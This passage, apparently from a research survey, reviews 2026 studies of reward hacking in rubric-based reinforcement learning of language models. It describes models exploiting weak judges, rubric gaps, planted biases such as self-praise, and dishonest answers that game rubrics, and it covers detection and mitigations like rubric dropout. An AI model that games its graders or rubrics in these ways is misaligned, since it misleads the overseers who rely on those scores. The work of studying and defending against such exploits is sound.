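The gap is smaller when measured by training time because the computer can generate many endings at once and doesn't train on them. Still, none of the dense rewards in the table beat ordinary GRPO on either measure. In a separate study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues gave four versions of the Monte-Carlo reward as much training time as ordinary GRPO. None did better, although the shortfall of the version that needed the least compute was too uncertain to rule out a small gain.

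The 1.5-point lead may also depend on the training recipe, because the Monte-Carlo reward showed no advantage after the same number of updates with another recipe. Giving this reward a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO, even though its updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues think the model may have over-optimized the step scores.

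The 91% figure doesn't apply to an LLM judge, which reads a draft and writes a short verdict instead of finishing the task repeatedly. A judge can still require a lot of computation. Scoring thirty drafts per attempt on three criteria takes 360 verdicts for a group of four bus reports, compared with 12 for the final reports alone. But each attempt at a long task already takes dozens of calls to a large model, so the verdicts may add proportionally less computation than the extra endings did.

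Step scores can even reduce total computation when they take little computation to produce and ordinary rewards waste many attempts. Hu and colleagues discard any group without a signal and run new attempts until they have enough useful groups. Each training step of the nine-billion-parameter model took 16.7 GPU-hours with pass-or-fail rewards and 9.0 with program-checked progress.

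## Training against judges: which errors the agents learn to exploit

Potential-based shaping preserves the final judge's mistakes, and several experiments from 2026 measure how far models learn to exploit them. Researchers train a model on one judge's scores and have stronger or independent judges score the same answers. Typically both sets of scores rise at first, and then only the training judge's scores keep rising.

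### Mistakes by the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, in some runs and from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models marked the answers against the same rubrics. At each check, some of the credit given by the training judge was new since the previous check. The table shows how much of this new credit all three panel models rejected.

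| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The judge agreed with the panel 83% of the time, but by the end of training about two thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points, so the problem is not limited to small models.

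On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 training steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

How many mistakes the stronger judge made is less clear. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved.

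Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds, which were about equally common. The bus rubric can illustrate each of them:

- **Part of a criterion is enough.** The rubric asks for the costs of both kinds of bus, and the judge accepts a report that covers only electric ones.
- **The judge fills in what is missing.** The report describes another city's electric buses, and the judge infers a comparison that the report never makes.
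- **The right topic is enough.** The report mentions cold weather without explaining what it does to a bus's range.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion such as the one on costs into several smaller ones might therefore help with either judge, though this was not tested.

They also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel's scores. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then compares how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model has learned to write such answers without being given the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when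 the measure peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping when the training judge's score was highest. These small differences show that the panel's score mostly stalled in those runs and did not collapse.

### Mistakes in the criteria

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

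On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or things it should avoid. The size of the reversal is partly due to the panel's instructions to score conciseness and to put a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, but the loss in factual correctness is not just a matter of taste.

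*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to adding up the criteria in a weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important point by covering several easy ones. In the experiment, a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics for 300 steps. Another language model then scored its answers on HealthBench, once against the detailed rubrics for each question and once against criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training.

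| Model | Detailed rubrics | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length alone does not explain the drop.

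The last row comes from a method that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose the costs and cold-weather criteria in the bus rubric form one group. A report that omits costs but meets the other two criteria scores 0.5 under the sum. With grouping, it earns only the comparison's 0.3 out of a total weight of 2.0, so it scores 0.15. The method also adds conditions under which a group fails, such as advice that delays urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the sum itself does harm. But even the full method left the model well below its score before training on the physicians' criteria.

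The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A developer could run this test on a rubric before paying for training.

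### Planted biases

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known ones. They describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

A model can learn to raise the bias but not the noise.

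True quality can't be observed, so they used an ordinary judge's score in its place. A second judge checked each response for one chosen feature, and the reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were specific words, a specific output format, phrases of blessing, and the model's praise for its own answer. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with each feature on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. The table shows when hacking began, defined as when both the gap between the two scores and the use of the feature had clearly risen.

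| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Training step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that training on the ordinary score already reinforces features common in good answers, so the model soon encounters the bonus. With only six runs, this is suggestive at most. No hacking appeared in the other two settings (blessings in the instruction task and output format in the health task), probably because the model hardly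 ever produced the feature.

Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on health questions without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The ordinary judge has its own biases, so its score only approximates quality, but the comparison between the two trained models doesn't depend on that score.

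A difficult feature also spreads slowly once the model has found it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. In training, use of the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

### Predicting the first loophole

These results suggest that a flaw in a judge matters only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction that developers can calculate before training. For each trick, they multiply how often the model produces it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

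exposure = responses per training step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose the model writes 256 responses per step. In 4% of them it merely asserts that its answer is correct, and the judge accepts this 30% of the time, so the trick earns a reward in an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1 responses per step. A lone "{" fools the judge 90% of the time, but the model writes it in only 0.3% of responses, so it is rewarded an average of 0.7 times per step. The assertion should therefore spread first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

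Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems. They first taught the model 14 known tricks at different frequencies by inserting them into example answers. They then trained it using only the verdicts of language-model judges as the reward. The judges compared its answers with a reference answer. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to spread had the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6 of them, and the trick that the model used most often did so in only 2.

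In six further runs, the researchers taught the model only two tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted one would spread and either the judge's error rate or the model's habits predicted the other. The trick predicted by exposure spread in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded these predictions in advance. They also repeated four of the earlier runs with a rule blocking one trick. A different trick spread in two of them, and exposure correctly predicted the winning trick in three of the four. Fixing the judge's most obvious flaw may therefore just lead the model to exploit another.

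The prediction covers only the first trick. Once most responses use it, GRPO compares them mainly with one another, and a second trick that the judge accepts more often can replace the first.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

This is 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64. On a hard problem, a successful trick is often the only accepted response in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

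The main weakness is that the researchers had to teach the tricks first. The untrained model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted them all. Every trick that spread in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. None of the three control runs, which skipped the teaching, showed any exploitation. The method also needs a list of tricks to look for. That list would be harder to write for a rubric on bus reports, where a trick might be a plausible but invented comparison instead of a stray bracket.

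### Rubrics written by language models

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers. Without training a model, they gave rubric writers 150 questions that could not be answered from the supplied documents, so an honest answer had to point out the gap or conflict in the evidence.

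One task requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents supplied with it don't contain that figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on one criterion, on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. A second model, which could see the rubric and tried to maximize its score, answered 0.0% and got 100 out of 100, while an honest answer got 36.

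A rubric counts as exploited if the attacking model's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a third model finds that the attacking answer breaks the rules for that question. These rules list what an honest answer may and may not claim, and the rubric writer never sees them. Rubrics from eleven models were exploitable on 8% to 26% of the 150 questions, and on 36% to 98% of 45 especially difficult questions. Rubrics written from the rules were never exploitable on the difficult questions, so those questions can be marked well.

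Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. On the difficult questions, it lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for the best model, Claude Opus 5, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The percentages depend heavily on which model checks for rule violations. On the same 45 rubrics and attacks, three different checkers gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The attacking model also reads the rubric and deliberately games it, whereas a model in training has to find a weakness by trial and error. The benchmark therefore shows that exploitable rubrics are common, but it doesn't measure how often training would exploit them.

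The right way to repair a rubric depends on its defect. *CARE* (2026) rewrites criteria that have loopholes and adds a criterion when the rubric fails to cover a new kind of bad answer. It makes these changes during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics beforehand.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria as they are but change which ones count. A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step, so they ignore a random part of it each time:

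1. The model writes 16 responses to a question.
2. The judge marks every response on every criterion.
3. A program randomly chooses which criteria to ignore, such as half of them, but always keeps at least three. The choice is the same for all 16 responses.
4. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that a response meets, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual.
5. At the next training step, the program makes a new choice. Tests always use the full rubric.

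If each response had its own subset of criteria, one could win just by getting an easier subset.

Suppose a rubric for reports on buses has six equally weighted criteria and the program ignores three at a time. Four reports would tie, except that one scores higher on the comparison criterion by inventing a comparison with another city. That report has an advantage of +1.73 when the criterion counts, but all four advantages are zero when the program ignores it, so training reinforces the invention only half the time.

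But an honest comparison would also earn credit only half the time. The method relies on good answers being better on many criteria at once, whereas a trick usually works on only one or two. If the program drops each criterion independently with a probability of 50%, the random variation is as large as the average signal for a response that is ahead on one criterion, but only half as large as the average signal for a response that is ahead by the same amount on each of four. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. By the same reasoning, dropping criteria would not stop a trick that raises the marks on all of them, such as confident padding.

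In one study, researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

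The next table shows the largest model's medical results, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score | Criteria that only the training judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| 20% | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| 40% | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| 60% | 27.7% | 37.8% |

Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. At 60%, the remaining criteria probably no longer cover enough of what makes an answer good. The gains were larger in science, where the average score rose from 50.4% to 56.8% with 30% of the criteria dropped and to 57.4% with 50% dropped. Giving more weight instead to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

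Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once. If two criteria both reward a trick, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes both 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons.

The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was the four-billion-parameter model on medicine. With half the criteria dropped, it scored 26.2% in its first run and 23.1% in a repeat, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between the two runs is larger than any difference in the table. Block Dropout's 2.8-point lead is measured against the weaker repeat, and neither of its two runs scored higher than the first run.

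Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest model lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a penalty for false claims.

### What intermediate rewards add

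All the training runs described so far reward only the finished response, with no intermediate rewards, so they show only that models exploit a judged base reward. Models also do this over several turns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained on its own conversations with a simulated user kept raising its reward while its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose and then fell. Some of its tricks, such as asking several questions at once, also appeared in single-response training.

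Intermediate rewards may also create incentives of their own. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, but it offers no experiment. Two results support the claim: process reward models taught agents to write needless steps, and agents rewarded for accurate predictions collapsed.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds a direct example from agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld. A separate scoring model normally gave the agents credit for each step, but in a control run a simple rule replaced it. The rule gave 0 to steps that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to all others. The agent soon took fewer steps that had no effect, but spent more of its time looking around and checking what it was carrying,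 which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. With the scoring model, such idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. At least in these single runs, better scores can remove an incentive that a crude rule creates.

The scores in that case came from a rule, but *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a rubric judge could have the same weakness. If a criterion asks an agent to keep fixing and retesting its code, the agent can run the same test command several times and be scored as if it had done so. The paper's remedy is a set of automatic checks that can subtract reward for such patterns but never add any. It doesn't report how often agents used the trick.

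A clean test would train identical agents on the same rubric, applied only at the end for one group and at every step for the other, and have an independent judge measure exploitation. No published experiment appears to do this. Four come close:

- Xie and colleagues compared rubric scores for whole solutions with scores for single steps. On a set of competition problems, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. But the step version also changed how the method normalized the scores and combined them with the reward for the answer. Each criterion also counts only once per solution, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly.
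- *DRACO* (2026) divides an attempt's advantage among its steps according to which ones the judge cites. The total stays the same, so the method tests where credit should go and not what extra rewards do.
- *ARBOR* (2026) compares rubrics for the steps of a search with a rubric for the whole attempt, but the two kinds contain different criteria.
- *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (2026) found that a drawing agent did better with a reward for every stage than with one for the finished picture. It used no rubric and didn't measure exploitation.

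Even without such a test, we can separate the two kinds of exploit with arithmetic. Suppose γ is 1 and the bus agent starts with an empty draft that scores 0. It writes an honest draft that scores 0.725. Adding an invented comparison raises the judge's score to 0.875, and deleting it lowers the score again. The table compares two rewards, each added to the judge's final mark. The first rewards every rise in the score, while the second equals the change in score, with the final potential set to 0.

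| Route | Deserved mark | Judge's final mark | With every rise rewarded | With changes in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and submit | 0.725 | 0.725 | 1.45 | 0.725 |
| Add and delete the invention four times, then submit | 0.725 | 0.725 | 2.05 | 0.725 |
| Add the invention and submit | 0.725 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| Add and delete it four times, add it again, then submit | 0.725 | 0.875 | 2.35 | 0.875 |

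If a judge scores a report 0.15 higher for containing an invented claim, rewarding every rise in score without penalizing falls lets the agent gain 0.15 each time it adds the claim, even if it removes the claim before submitting. Penalizing falls by the same amount removes this exploit, but the final judge still gives an extra 0.15 to a report that contains the claim.

If a more careful judge awards the final mark and rejects the invention, every route in the last column earns 0.725. The agent then gains nothing over the whole attempt by fooling the judge that scores the drafts.

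These totals show which policy is best, but not what the agent will learn first. If training credits each turn with its own change in score, the agent gains 0.15 as soon as it adds the invention, even with the careful final judge, so it may add inventions more often. If the final judge accepts them too, the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that inventions would become common sooner, though nobody has measured this.
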